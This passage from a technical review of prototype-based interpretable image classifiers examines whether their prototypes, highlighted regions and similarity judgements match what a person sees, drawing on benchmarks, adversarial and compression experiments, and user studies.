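Several patches help only if they have something in common. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) argue in *PIP-Net* that earlier training methods could produce prototypes whose patches share no feature. In their example, cartoon scenes belong to the class "happy" if they contain a sun or a dog. A network trained to find the same prototypes in all images of a class could learn one prototype for both the sun and the dog. It would classify every scene correctly, but a person would not see that prototype as a single thing.

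PIP-Net's backbone outputs a grid with $D$ numbers at each position. Each of these $D$ channels is a prototype, so the model has no separate list of prototype vectors. With one of the two backbones tested, the grid measures 26 by 26 and has 768 channels.

A softmax at each position turns the numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, which pushes each latent patch towards a single channel. If $z_{h,w,d}$ is the probability that the patch at position $(h,w)$ belongs to channel $d$, the presence score $p_d$ and the score $o_k$ for class $k$ are

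$$p_d = \max_{h,w} z_{h,w,d}, \qquad o_k = \sum_d p_d\,\omega_{dk}, \qquad \omega_{dk} \ge 0$$

where $\omega_{dk}$ is the weight that connects prototype $d$ to class $k$. No weight is negative, so finding a prototype can add to a class's score but never subtract from it. Each class score is therefore monotone in the presence scores, though not in the pixels.

The channels get their meaning from a pretraining stage that uses no class labels. PIP-Net makes two altered views of each training image, with changes small enough that a person would still consider them alike. The alignment loss then compares the probabilities $z'$ and $z''$ of corresponding patches in the two views:

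$$L_A = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\big(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\big)$$

where the grid has $H$ by $W$ positions and the dot multiplies matching probabilities and adds the results. With only two channels, suppose both views of a patch have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The product is 0.82, and the patch contributes 0.20 to the loss. If the second view reversed the probabilities, the contribution would be 1.71. If both views gave 0.5 and 0.5, it would be 0.69, so the loss favours decisive assignments as well as consistent ones.

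The network could reduce this loss to zero by assigning every patch of every image to the same channel. A second loss term prevents that by penalising any channel that is absent from a whole batch of training images. The penalty hardly depends on how often a channel occurs, so a prototype such as sky can remain common.

After pretraining, PIP-Net trains the whole network on class labels while keeping both loss terms. During this stage, it replaces each class score $o$ with $\log(o^2+1)$ before computing the classification loss. The logarithm reduces the benefit of large scores, so training tends to shrink the weights of irrelevant prototypes. With the 768-channel backbone, 99.3% of the weights for the bird species were zero after training.

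PIP-Net can also abstain. ProtoPNet's final softmax always distributes 100% of the probability among the known classes, even when the image belongs to none of them. PIP-Net uses a softmax over the classes only during training. At test time it outputs the raw scores, which are all near zero if the image contains no relevant prototype.

Nauta and colleagues tested whether a network trained on cats and dogs would abstain when shown other objects. With thresholds set to accept 95% of the cat and dog photographs as familiar, the network wrongly accepted 0.9% of the car photographs and 12.9% of the bird photographs. Even for an unfamiliar object, the probabilities for each patch add up to 1 across the channels, so the class scores stay low enough for the network to abstain only if the patches fall into channels with little or no weight, or spread thinly over many channels.

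Because PIP-Net takes the maximum over positions, it detects whether a prototype is present but not how many times it occurs. It may therefore fail to distinguish classes that differ only in that number.

### Is a channel an exemplar?

An exemplar is a particular case that stands for others. A ProtoPNet prototype is an exemplar after projection, because the network compares a photograph with the vector of an actual training patch. A PIP-Net channel has no such patch. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) notes that PIP-Net has no separate prototype layer and uses extra loss terms to make the backbone's own features interpretable. The pictures that illustrate a channel are found by a search after training. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) write in *Personalized Interpretability* that PIP-Net shows the ten training patches that activate the channel most.

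Researchers classify PIP-Net differently. Janusz and colleagues list its prototypes as ungrounded because they may not correspond to any real training patch. Song and colleagues call it a projection-based model, although the training procedure Nauta and colleagues describe has no projection step.

The test from the survey of language models gives a clearer answer. It checks whether changing a component changes the output. Changing a PIP-Net channel's presence score changes the class scores, so the channel is part of the computation. Replacing the ten patches displayed for that channel with ten others leaves the output the same. In ProtoPNet, projecting a prototype onto a different patch would change its vector and therefore its similarity scores. A PIP-Net channel is therefore a detector illustrated with examples rather than an exemplar. A reader who sees only the ten strongest activations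 has to assume that weaker ones show the same thing.

However, knowing the exact patch a prototype came from is not enough to determine what the prototype means. The reader learns that this patch gets the maximum score, but not which other patches score nearly as high. Seeing ten patches gives some idea of that range, and ProtoConcepts shows several patches per prototype for the same reason.

### Prototypes on a frozen backbone

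ProtoPNet and PIP-Net adjust the backbone during training, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. Several newer designs leave the backbone unchanged, and many of them use a vision foundation model, a large network already trained on a vast collection of images so that it can serve many purposes.

ProtoS-ViT works with any frozen vision transformer, according to Janusz and colleagues. Turbé, who also led the work on ProtoS-ViT, presented ProtoFM with Bjelogrlic and colleagues in *Tell me why* (2025). ProtoFM adds only about a million trainable parameters to the frozen network. A small added network transforms each patch's vector, and ProtoFM compares the result with the prototypes by cosine similarity. Like PIP-Net, it is trained to match corresponding patches in two views of an image to the same prototype. It scores a prototype by averaging its few highest activations instead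 of using only the maximum.

ProtoQuant freezes the backbone and learns its prototypes without class labels. It keeps a codebook, a fixed-size list of vectors, with about ten entries per class as a rule of thumb. For each latent patch of the training images, it finds the entry with the highest cosine similarity and moves that entry closer to the patch. A second stage learns non-negative weights from the entries to the classes. One aim is to keep prototype scores stable when an irrelevant part of the image changes.

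Janusz and colleagues describe ProtoQuant's entries as grounded in the training data, but the entries are not copies of training patches. With the assignments fixed, the squared distance that ProtoQuant minimises is smallest when each entry equals the average of its assigned patches. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, by Zhu, Fan and colleagues, presents a related method that clusters the patch vectors of each class and uses the cluster means as prototypes without projecting them onto real examples. Song and colleagues criticise this method for stopping at averages. By that standard, ProtoQuant's entries are not exemplars either.

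With the backbone frozen, training on the new task can't change the features to suit the prototypes. But ProtoQuant starts from a network that already classifies images, so the backbone may still identify the class before its features are compared with any prototype.

### Prototypes from heart recordings

Of the 53 papers that Elhadri and colleagues surveyed, 42 concern images, four concern sequences and two concern text. They list how to define a prototype for text or sensor data as an open problem. A text prototype could be a word, a sentence or a whole document, and a stretch of sensor data may mean little to non-specialists. They mention one network whose prototypes combine several kinds of data over time and cannot be converted back into a form that people could inspect.

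In ProtoSSL, Song and colleagues apply prototypes to electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity over time. Labelled ECGs are scarce, and prototypes learned for one set of diagnoses don't carry over to another, so ProtoSSL learns a bank of prototypes from unlabelled recordings and assigns them to diagnoses later.

The backbone, an encoder, turns a recording into one or more vectors. ProtoSSL measures their similarity to every prototype in the bank to get a list of activations. During pretraining, it takes two ECGs from the same patient and adjusts the encoder and the prototypes so that the two lists become more alike than lists from different patients. Another loss term spreads the prototypes out to discourage duplicates.

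This training rewards any pattern that stays constant within a patient, and some of those patterns may be unrelated to disease, so the next stage has to select useful ones for each diagnosis. ProtoSSL gives every diagnosis the same number of prototypes and assigns them all together by solving a linear assignment problem.

Assigning prototypes together can give a better total fit than assigning them one at a time. Suppose prototype A has a fit score of 0.9 for an irregular rhythm and 0.8 for a blocked signal, while prototype B scores 0.8 and 0.3. Assigning A first to its best match, the irregular rhythm, leaves B with the blocked signal and gives a total of 1.2. Assigning A to the blocked signal and B to the irregular rhythm gives 1.6.

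Projection then replaces each assigned prototype with the most similar vector from a real recording that has the diagnosis. A doctor can inspect that recording, or the relevant stretch of it, beside the new patient's. ProtoSSL then trains a classifier on the similarities. In tests on six ECG data sets, it did better than prototype networks trained directly on labels when few labelled examples were available (as few as 256). Evaluators also rated its explanations more highly. The method extends to sound, where the paired inputs are two segments of one audio recording.

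### Prototypes that carry names

None of these prototypes comes with a description of what it shows. A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, predicts named concepts, such as "has stripes", and then classifies the image from those concepts alone. But it doesn't show which visual features it uses to predict each concept, so it might be detecting a background that usually appears with stripes.

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) attaches each named concept to pictures. A segmentation network first cuts parts out of the image. For each part, the model selects the most similar prototype and assigns that prototype's concepts to the part. A final step predicts the class from the concepts of all the parts. A table lists every prototype's picture beside its concepts, so if only two prototypes are marked "red", "red" means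 "looks like the first picture or the second".

This either-or case resembles that of the sun and the dog, but here each alternative has its own picture, so the reader can check both. A user who disagrees with the table can relabel a prototype, delete it or add a new picture. The drawback is that training needs concept labels as well as class labels, along with a way to segment the images.

The model brings back the decoder that ProtoPNet dropped and uses it to generate a picture of each prototype. Halfway through training, the model replaces each prototype with the nearest real image part. It also converts each picture back into a vector and uses that vector for its comparisons, so a prototype contains no information that is missing from its picture. The reader still can't tell which features of the picture matter.

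### Several features in one patch

A patch from a photograph of a bird may show an eye, a dark stripe and some sky at once, and neither the picture nor the similarity score shows which of these the network responded to. Elhadri and colleagues describe this problem in a network that estimates house prices from pictures of neighbourhoods. Its prototypes are large patches with so many elements that the decisive one is impossible to identify, and they warn that readers may then find whatever they already expected. More examples can help if they vary. If a stripe appears against sky in one patch and against leaves in another, the sky is a less likely explanation. One later network reports the role of colour separately, but shape and texture remain mixed together.

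The problem is different when one prototype responds to different features in different images. Michalski and colleagues call a PIP-Net prototype inconsistent if its strongest patches contain at least two groups with distinct visual features. One of their examples combines throats and heads of different colours. Such a prototype still has a definite meaning, "one of these or the other", but a reader who saw patches from only one group would misinterpret it.

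PIP-Net reduces this mixing but does not eliminate it. Nauta and colleagues measured purity, the degree to which a prototype's ten strongest patches contain the same body part. With the same type of backbone, PIP-Net averaged 0.63 on training images, compared with 0.44 for ProtoPNet. PIP-Net reached 0.92 with a newer backbone, so the choice of backbone mattered at least as much as the new method. Pretraining alone gave 0.29 with the older backbone, which suggests that aligning two views of an image is not enough to make a prototype represent a single part.

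Michalski and colleagues start from the purer version and let users split the inconsistent prototypes that remain. Their method, YoursProtoP, copies the part of the network that produces an inconsistent prototype's channel, then trains the original on one group of patches and the copy on the other. To suggest which channels to split, it searches for groups of patches whose vectors are similar within each group but different between groups. Because this search relies on the network's vectors, it finds only one group if the backbone gives a throat and a head nearly the same vector. Only a person looking at the patches would then notice the mixture.

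## Does the highlighted region show what the network compared?

The second premise of the argument for prototype networks is that the boxes in an explanation contain what the network compared. ProtoPNet draws these boxes by enlarging the 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores, which assumes that each latent patch depends only on the part of the photograph at its own grid position. In a deep network, a latent patch can depend on much more of the photograph.

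### How much of the photograph one latent patch depends on

The receptive field of a grid position is the set of pixels that can affect its value. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of the previous layer's outputs. If the windows are 3 wide, an output of the first layer depends on a strip 3 pixels across. An output of the second layer depends on three neighbouring outputs of the first, which together cover 5 pixels. In general, a layer with windows of width $k$ widens the receptive field from $r$ to

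$$r' = r + (k-1)\,j$$

where $j$ is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer's input. Pooling layers shrink the grid by merging neighbouring positions. Each one that halves the grid doubles $j$, so later layers widen the receptive field faster.

VGG16, a standard backbone, has five blocks. Each block contains two or three convolutional layers with windows of 3, followed by a pooling layer with windows of 2. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the formula gives these widths:

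| After block | Grid | Pixels per grid square | Width of receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 44 |
| 4 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 100 |
| 5 | 7 × 7 | 32 | 212 |

In the enlarged map, a latent patch corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, but its value can depend on a square 212 pixels wide, which has 44 times the area. For the middle patch, the larger square covers nearly the whole photograph. The same calculation for ResNet34, another common backbone, gives a width of 899 pixels, so every latent patch can depend on every pixel. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) points out that ProtoPNet's code computes the size of the receptive field but never uses it.

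The receptive field only limits which pixels can affect the comparison. Most pixels inside it may have a negligible effect, so it takes experiments to find out which ones matter.

### Two reasons a box can mislead

Suppose a box marks a branch beside a sparrow's head. The score may have come from the head and the box may be in the wrong place, in which case a better drawing method would correct the explanation without changing the network. Or the network may have responded to both the branch and the head. An accurate box would then cover both, and comparing heads alone would require a different network.

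A box can also hide a problem by fitting neatly around the bird's head when the score came partly from the branch. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work in which ProtoPNet's drawings concealed a "Clever Hans" effect, where a network relies on a confound such as a watermark.

### Testing the drawing

To test the drawing separately, one can keep the network fixed and compare different ways of drawing the same score. The experiments in Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, did this for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on photographs of birds and cars. They compared enlargement with two methods that trace a similarity score back to the pixels:

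- SmoothGrads measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, averages the result over noisy copies of the image and multiplies it by the pixel's value.
- Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) starts from the score and divides it among the units that contributed to it, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels.

The first test blackened the pixels that each method ranked highest, up to 2% of the image, and recorded what share of the similarity score remained. The average share should be low if the method has found the pixels that matter to the score. For ProtoTree on bird photographs, the average share was 0.95 with enlargement, hardly better than the 0.98 for randomly chosen pixels. It was 0.82 with SmoothGrads and 0.65 with PRP.

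The gap between enlargement and PRP was smaller for ProtoPNet on birds, where the figures were 0.71 and 0.61 with a ResNet50 backbone. Xu-Darme and colleagues had cropped those photographs to the bird, which makes a box less likely to miss it. On the car photographs, ProtoPNet's figures were 0.88 for enlargement and 0.68 for PRP.

The second test counted a region as irrelevant if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. With enlargement, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching regions in test photographs were irrelevant. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%. The network was the same in both cases, so enlargement caused nearly all of its apparent reliance on the background. This weakens Nauta and colleagues' example of a ProtoTree test that relied on a green leaf, because ProtoTree uses enlargement to draw its prototypes.

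For ProtoPNet with a VGG19 backbone, PRP reduced the share of irrelevant highlighted regions in test photographs only from 23.3% to 16.6%. In the remaining cases, the network may really have used the background.

The deletion test also roughly measures how much of the image the scores depend on. For ProtoPNet's prototypes with ResNet50, blackening less than 2% of the image removed 80% of the score. That is about the area of one grid square, although the pixels need not form a square. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG19, the same drop required blackening about 7% of the image. ProtoPNet needed the larger area with VGG19 even though VGG19 has a smaller receptive field than ResNet50, so the size of the receptive field does not predict how large an area produces most of the score.

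### Repairing the drawing

PRP and SmoothGrads improve the highlighting, but both are post hoc methods applied to a network that is supposed to be interpretable without them, so their own faithfulness needs testing. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, tested PRP on ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. They drew a PRP box for each of the five highest-scoring prototypes in a bird photograph, added slight random noise to the pixels outside the box, and drew the box again.

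The scores changed by an average of 0.03% for PIP-Net, 3.7% for ProtoPNet and 44% for ProtoPool. The new boxes overlapped the old ones by 57%, 57% and 55% respectively, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. The boxes moved about as much when the scores barely changed as when they changed a lot. PRP can therefore find more of the relevant pixels than enlargement does and still locate them inconsistently.

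*Keep the Faith* introduces ProtoPFaith, which replaces enlargement with Shapley values. The Shapley value of a pixel or region is its average contribution to the score over all possible orders of revealing the parts of the image. Suppose a head prototype scores 3 when both a head and a branch are visible, 2 when only the head is visible, and 0 when the head is hidden. If the head is revealed first, it adds 2 and the branch then adds 1. If the branch is revealed first, it adds 0 and the head then adds 3. The averages are 2.5 for the head and 0.5 for the branch, which sum to the full score of 3.

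A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, far too many to try every order, so any practical method has to approximate. The example also shows that a better drawing of the highlighted region doesn't change the network. The branch correctly gets a share of the score because this network uses it, so the reader learns that the network compared more than the heads.

A network can also have layers that make an exact division of the score possible. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, do this for a network that computes with learned concepts instead of prototypes. It uses B-cos layers, which multiply the input by a matrix of weights that depends on the input itself. However many such layers follow one another, the result is still one matrix times the image:

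$$f(x) = \tilde{W}(x)\,x$$

Each concept's activation is therefore the sum of contributions from individual pixels, with no enlargement or approximation. As in the PiNets described earlier, the coefficients change with the image. Blackening one pixel would also change the other pixels' coefficients, so a pixel's contribution is not the amount by which the activation would fall without it.

### Testing whether outside pixels matter

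Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, ask how much a prototype's scores can change if one alters only pixels outside the highlighted region. They define the misalignment of an explanation as the largest such change:

$$\Delta = \max_{\bar{x}}\ \lVert \text{sim}(p, f(x)) - \text{sim}(p, f(\bar{x})) \rVert$$

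where $\text{sim}(p, f(x))$ is the map of similarity scores for prototype $p$ and $\bar{x}$ is any version of image $x$ that differs only outside the region. If Δ is zero, the outside pixels do not matter.

The benchmark can't test every possible alteration, so it searches for a harmful one. For each bird photograph, it takes the highest-scoring prototype, draws that prototype's box, and changes the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower the prototype's score. It then measures how much of the score is lost and how far the box moves. The search may miss the worst alteration, so the results can understate the misalignment.

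With a ResNet34 backbone, ProtoPNet lost 23.7% of the score on average. TesNet, which scores a latent patch by its projection onto the prototype vector instead of by distance, lost only 3.4%. Sacha and colleagues suspect that this similarity measure explains TesNet's smaller loss, because removing its special loss terms did not make TesNet less robust.

The percentages are hard to compare between networks that score similarity differently. If a patch's squared distance from a prototype doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, ProtoPNet's score falls by 21%, while ProtoTree's falls by less than 10%. ProtoTree lost a smaller share of its score (6.5%) than ProtoPNet, but its accuracy fell further, from 82.5% to 70.4%. The altered pixels may include other parts of the bird that the network rightly uses, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove misalignment.

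The benchmark alone can't show whether a score fell because the box missed the relevant part or because the network used context around the box. In Schlinge and colleagues' test, random noise outside the box changed ProtoPNet's scores by only 3.7%. Their boxes and trained networks were different, but the contrast suggests that many changes outside a box have little effect even when a targeted change has a large one.

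This may also explain why the two kinds of test give conflicting results about backbones. In the benchmark, ProtoPNet lost only 7.0% of the score with VGG16, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to the narrower receptive field. A targeted alteration can add up faint effects from any pixel in the receptive field, so a narrower field gives it fewer pixels to use. The deletion test measures where most of the score comes from, and VGG19 needed a larger area than ResNet50.

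### Training the network to match the box

Sacha and colleagues fix the misalignment by changing the network rather than the rule for drawing the highlighted region. Their first technique, masking augmentation, covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise so that the network learns not to depend on any one region. Their second technique adds an alignment loss. The network processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's highlighted region blacked out, and the loss penalises any difference between the two maps of similarity scores.

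The table gives the results on bird photographs before and after the best combination of these techniques for each network. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Box overlap lost | Score lost | Accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy, altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 → 8.5 | 23.7 → 1.7 | 76.4 → 76.5 | 68.2 → 74.0 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 → 20.7 | 6.5 → 1.7 | 82.5 → 82.9 | 70.4 → 78.0 |
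| ProtoPool | 31.8 → 30.0 | 11.2 → 8.4 | 80.8 → 81.2 | 76.0 → 77.4 |
| TesNet | 16.0 → 9.0 | 3.4 → 0.1 | 81.6 → 82.6 | 75.8 → 81.5 |

ProtoPNet improved the most, and ProtoPool hardly improved at all. None of the four became less accurate on the original photographs, but computing the alignment loss lengthened training by about 40%.

On the car photographs, the two techniques worked better together. Masking alone left ProtoPNet's drop in score at 28%. The alignment loss alone reduced the drop to 1.7%, but accuracy on the altered photographs stayed at about 78%, so it protected the attacked prototype's score but not the prediction. With both techniques, the drop in score was 1.3% and accuracy on the altered photographs rose to 86.4%.

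IAIA-BL, a prototype network that classifies masses in mammograms, learns from regions marked by radiologists. When a training image has these marks, an extra loss term penalises prototypes that activate outside them, which discourages matches to irrelevant tissue. But the penalty only constrains where the match lies, and a latent patch inside the marked region can still depend on pixels outside it. The alignment loss addresses this dependence, although it doesn't use information about which regions are medically relevant.

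### Whether a prototype marks the same part in every image

Even an accurate box shows only one match, but a reader who sees a prototype matched to a bird's head will expect it to match heads in other photographs too. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) test this expectation in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, using the bird collection's annotations, which locate 15 body parts. They centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on the peak of the enlarged similarity map and list the parts inside it.

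A prototype counts as consistent if the same part falls inside its box in at least 80% of the test photographs of its class. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that pass. The stability score is the percentage of cases in which the list of parts stays exactly the same after random noise has altered the photograph. With a ResNet34 backbone, the results were:

| Network | Consistency | Stability |
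|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 |
| Huang and colleagues' revised ProtoPNet | 52.9 | 66.3 |
| The same with both added modules | 70.6 | 72.1 |

ProtoPNet's consistency score did not exceed 31.6 on any of the five backbones tested. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of its prototypes are not interpretable, because they do not represent the same part in different images.

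That conclusion depends on the enlarged map, which both scores use to locate the part. ProtoTree, whose enlarged maps were nearly as bad as random pixels in the deletion test, also has the lowest consistency and stability. Some of its prototypes may respond to one part even though their boxes fall on several. But the test is also lenient, because the box covers about a tenth of the photograph and can contain several parts.

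Huang and colleagues' revised ProtoPNet measures similarity as TesNet does and has a loss term that keeps prototypes of the same class different from one another. It also has two new modules. Score aggregation lets each prototype affect only its own class, so a wing prototype for one sparrow species no longer has to score low on the nearly identical wing of another. This raised consistency from 52.9 to 67.5. Shallow-deep feature alignment makes the final grid preserve the layout of an early layer, whose positions have small receptive fields. It increased the similarity between the two layouts from 12.4% to 70.8%, but raised consistency by only another 3.1 points. With this backbone, most of the improvement came from the similarity measure, loss term and score aggregation, and much less came from restoring the layout.

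Schlinge and colleagues measured consistency with PRP instead of enlargement and still found it low for ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, though slightly higher for PIP-Net than for the other two. Poor enlargement is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the low scores, though PRP's unstable boxes may also have lowered them. They also found that many of ProtoPool's prototypes fell on the background and that ProtoPNet's mixed bird and background. Their networks were less accurate than the originals, by 5 to 10 percentage points for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool and about 8 for PIP-Net, so the originals might have done better.

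Some of their measurements use the grid directly and do not depend on any drawing. When they slightly altered whole bird photographs, the best match moved by an average of 1.2 grid steps for ProtoPNet and 2.6 for ProtoPool, but only 0.05 for PIP-Net. The areas where an image's five highest-scoring prototypes were active overlapped by about 60% for ProtoPNet and 84% for ProtoPool, and not at all for PIP-Net. Five boxes in a ProtoPool explanation may therefore mark nearly the same place.

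Part annotations are an imperfect standard. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues give examples of learned concepts that annotations miss, such as a ship's unlabelled mast and the blaze on a dog's face, which is finer than any labelled part. A network could respond to such a feature every time and still fail the consistency test. The researchers instead use the features of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, to compare the regions that activate a concept. This method needs no labels, but its result depends on which regions another neural network represents as similar.

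The choice of images also affects the result. In Schlinge and colleagues' evaluation, PIP-Net's consistency was notably lower than the purity Nauta and colleagues had reported. Purity was measured on a prototype's ten strongest patches, while consistency also covers photographs with weaker matches.

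## Does the network's similarity match a person's?

Even if a box correctly shows that a network compared one bird's head with another's, the explanation still depends on the third premise, that what is similar for the network is similar for a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) take this premise to mean that a ProtoPNet must treat two image patches as similar if and only if a human does. They argue that showing someone a match explains a decision only if that person finds the two parts similar for the same reasons.

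Requiring a network and a person to judge similarity for the same reasons is stricter than requiring their judgments to agree. Both could match two pelicans' beaks, the person by their shape and the network by their colour. They would then disagree about a beak with the same shape and a different colour.

Either direction of the equivalence can fail without the other, so Hoffmann and colleagues tested each in a separate experiment. They trained ProtoPNets on the bird photographs with three backbones (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19), following Chen and colleagues' settings.

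### A head prototype that matches a stomach

The first experiment shows that patches can be similar for the network without looking similar to a person. It starts with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matches it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. An optimiser then searches for faint noise that moves the match elsewhere, for example to the stomach:

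$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{q\in S'} s_q(x+\delta)\;-\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{q\in S} s_q(x+\delta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le \frac{8}{255}$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $\delta$ is the noise, and $s_q$ is the prototype's similarity score at grid position $q$. The set $S$ contains the positions of the original match, and $S'$ contains the positions the match should move to. The limit means that no colour value changes by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice.

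In one example, the head prototype scored higher on the stomach in the altered photograph than on the head in the original. The network still classified all the altered photographs correctly, so a correct prediction does not guarantee a sensible explanation.

Hoffmann and colleagues tried the attack on the five highest-scoring prototypes in each of 200 photographs. They counted it as a success if at least one of the five scored higher at the new position than at the old one. The success rate was 99.5% with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. This criterion is lenient because one prototype in five is enough and the new position can be anywhere else in the grid, not only somewhere absurd. Some of the attack's successes may also reflect errors in location rather than similarity, since a latent patch at the stomach can depend on pixels from the head.

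Adversarial training, which adds this kind of noise to the training images, reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34. Elhadri and colleagues still list adversarial attacks among the open safety concerns for prototype networks.

### A match that depends on compression

Conversely, the second experiment tests whether patches that look similar to a person are also similar for the network. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and compressed their training photographs as JPEG files at 20% quality, which leaves faint traces that people barely notice. Similar differences in compression could occur by accident in a data set that combines photographs from several sources.

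They then compared the scores for compressed and original versions of test photographs of the compressed species. The prototype that scored highest on the compressed version often scored much lower on the original. The scores also shrank by different proportions, so different prototypes scored highest. A reader who saw a bird's head in a compressed photograph matched to a prototype of a head would not learn that the score depended on the compression.

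To counter this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained new networks on images that each had a 50% chance of being compressed, whatever the species. The table gives the percentage accuracy of both sets of networks. In the "half compressed" test set, the compressed images are of the same 100 species as in the original training set.

| Backbone | Trained with 100 species compressed: half compressed test set | Same network: original test set | Trained with random compression: half compressed test set | Same network: original test set |
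|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

Random compression made the scores steadier but did not completely remove the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues write that their countermeasures reduce accuracy, but this one reduced it by at most about 2 percentage points on the original photographs, where ProtoPNets trained without any compression reached 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4%. The larger drop on the half-compressed test set probably reflects the loss of a shortcut. When only 100 species are compressed, the compression traces alone rule out half of the possible answers.

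Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototype explanations are useful in general. They consider the flaws minor for birds, where a person easily notices an absurd match, and more serious for medical images. They suspect that noise in MRI and ultrasound images could cause similar failures, but did not test this.

### Why training does not produce human similarity

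A network can classify well even when the prototypes and the regions it matches to them don't look similar to a person. While preparing a user study for *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) trained TesNet to distinguish seven groups of animals, including foxes, wolves and domestic cats, with one prototype per group. It reached about 88% accuracy, but the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

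The network only needs to tell the classes apart. A photograph of a fox can be far from the fox prototype and still be classified correctly, as long as it is even further from the other six prototypes. The reader is told that the photograph resembles the fox prototype, but the classification depends only on which prototype is closest.

### Do people see the same likenesses?

The two experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues used deliberate noise and an artificial training set, so they do not show how often the network's similarity departs from a person's on ordinary photographs. To find out, Davoodi and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants had to pass a qualifying test, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed control questions hidden among the real ones.

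The study covered six prototype networks and three collections of photographs: birds, cars and the seven groups of animals. One of the networks, SPARROW, is a ProtoPNet variant with extra loss terms that keep its prototypes distinct and narrow in scope. The pictures had an outline around the area where the prototype's activation exceeded 70%, instead of ProtoPNet's rectangles.

In one task, participants saw two prototypes from different networks and chose the one whose outline marked a relevant, identifying part of the subject. In another, they saw two matches, each pairing a prototype with the region it matched in a new photograph, and chose the match whose regions were conceptually closer. In either task, they could also choose both or neither. The table shows how often participants accepted each network's prototypes and matches, in per cent.

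| Network | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 |

For every network, participants accepted fewer than half of the matches, even though these came from the most important prototypes for each photograph. ProtoTree shows that a prototype can make sense by itself and still match regions that look different to a person.

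The low figures may have causes other than a difference between the network's similarity and a person's. The outlines come from the network's activation map, so some may mark the wrong region. The task may also be strict. Davoodi and colleagues included a baseline called ACE, a method that groups image segments by their features in a trained network. Participants accepted only 30.6% of its pairs, although both patches in each pair came from the same group.

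An earlier study, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), asked participants to rate the similarity of each match on a scale and compared their ratings with the network's scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, or almost none.

The result for ProtoPNet is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues found rank correlations of −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in another. They treat a negative correlation as agreement, presumably because rank 1 is the best match. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and they conclude that the network's judgement differs from people's. But the reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, match what these correlations would give with only ten data points. With so few, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.63 to be significant, so these results cannot establish either agreement or a gap.

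Davoodi and colleagues also object to the ratings, because people differ in how they use a scale for a vague concept. They ask people to make simpler choices instead, which avoids this problem and provides better evidence that ProtoPNet's matches often look wrong to people.

### Can people spot a wrong prediction?

Someone might disagree with many of a network's matches but still find its explanations useful for catching errors. Kim and colleagues tested this with 50 Mechanical Turk workers for each combination of method and task. They used bird photographs and left out the species names so participants had to rely on the explanations.

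They compared the two prototype networks with two methods that produce heat maps. Grad-CAM is a post hoc saliency method. BagNet is interpretable by design and adds up the evidence from small regions of the image.

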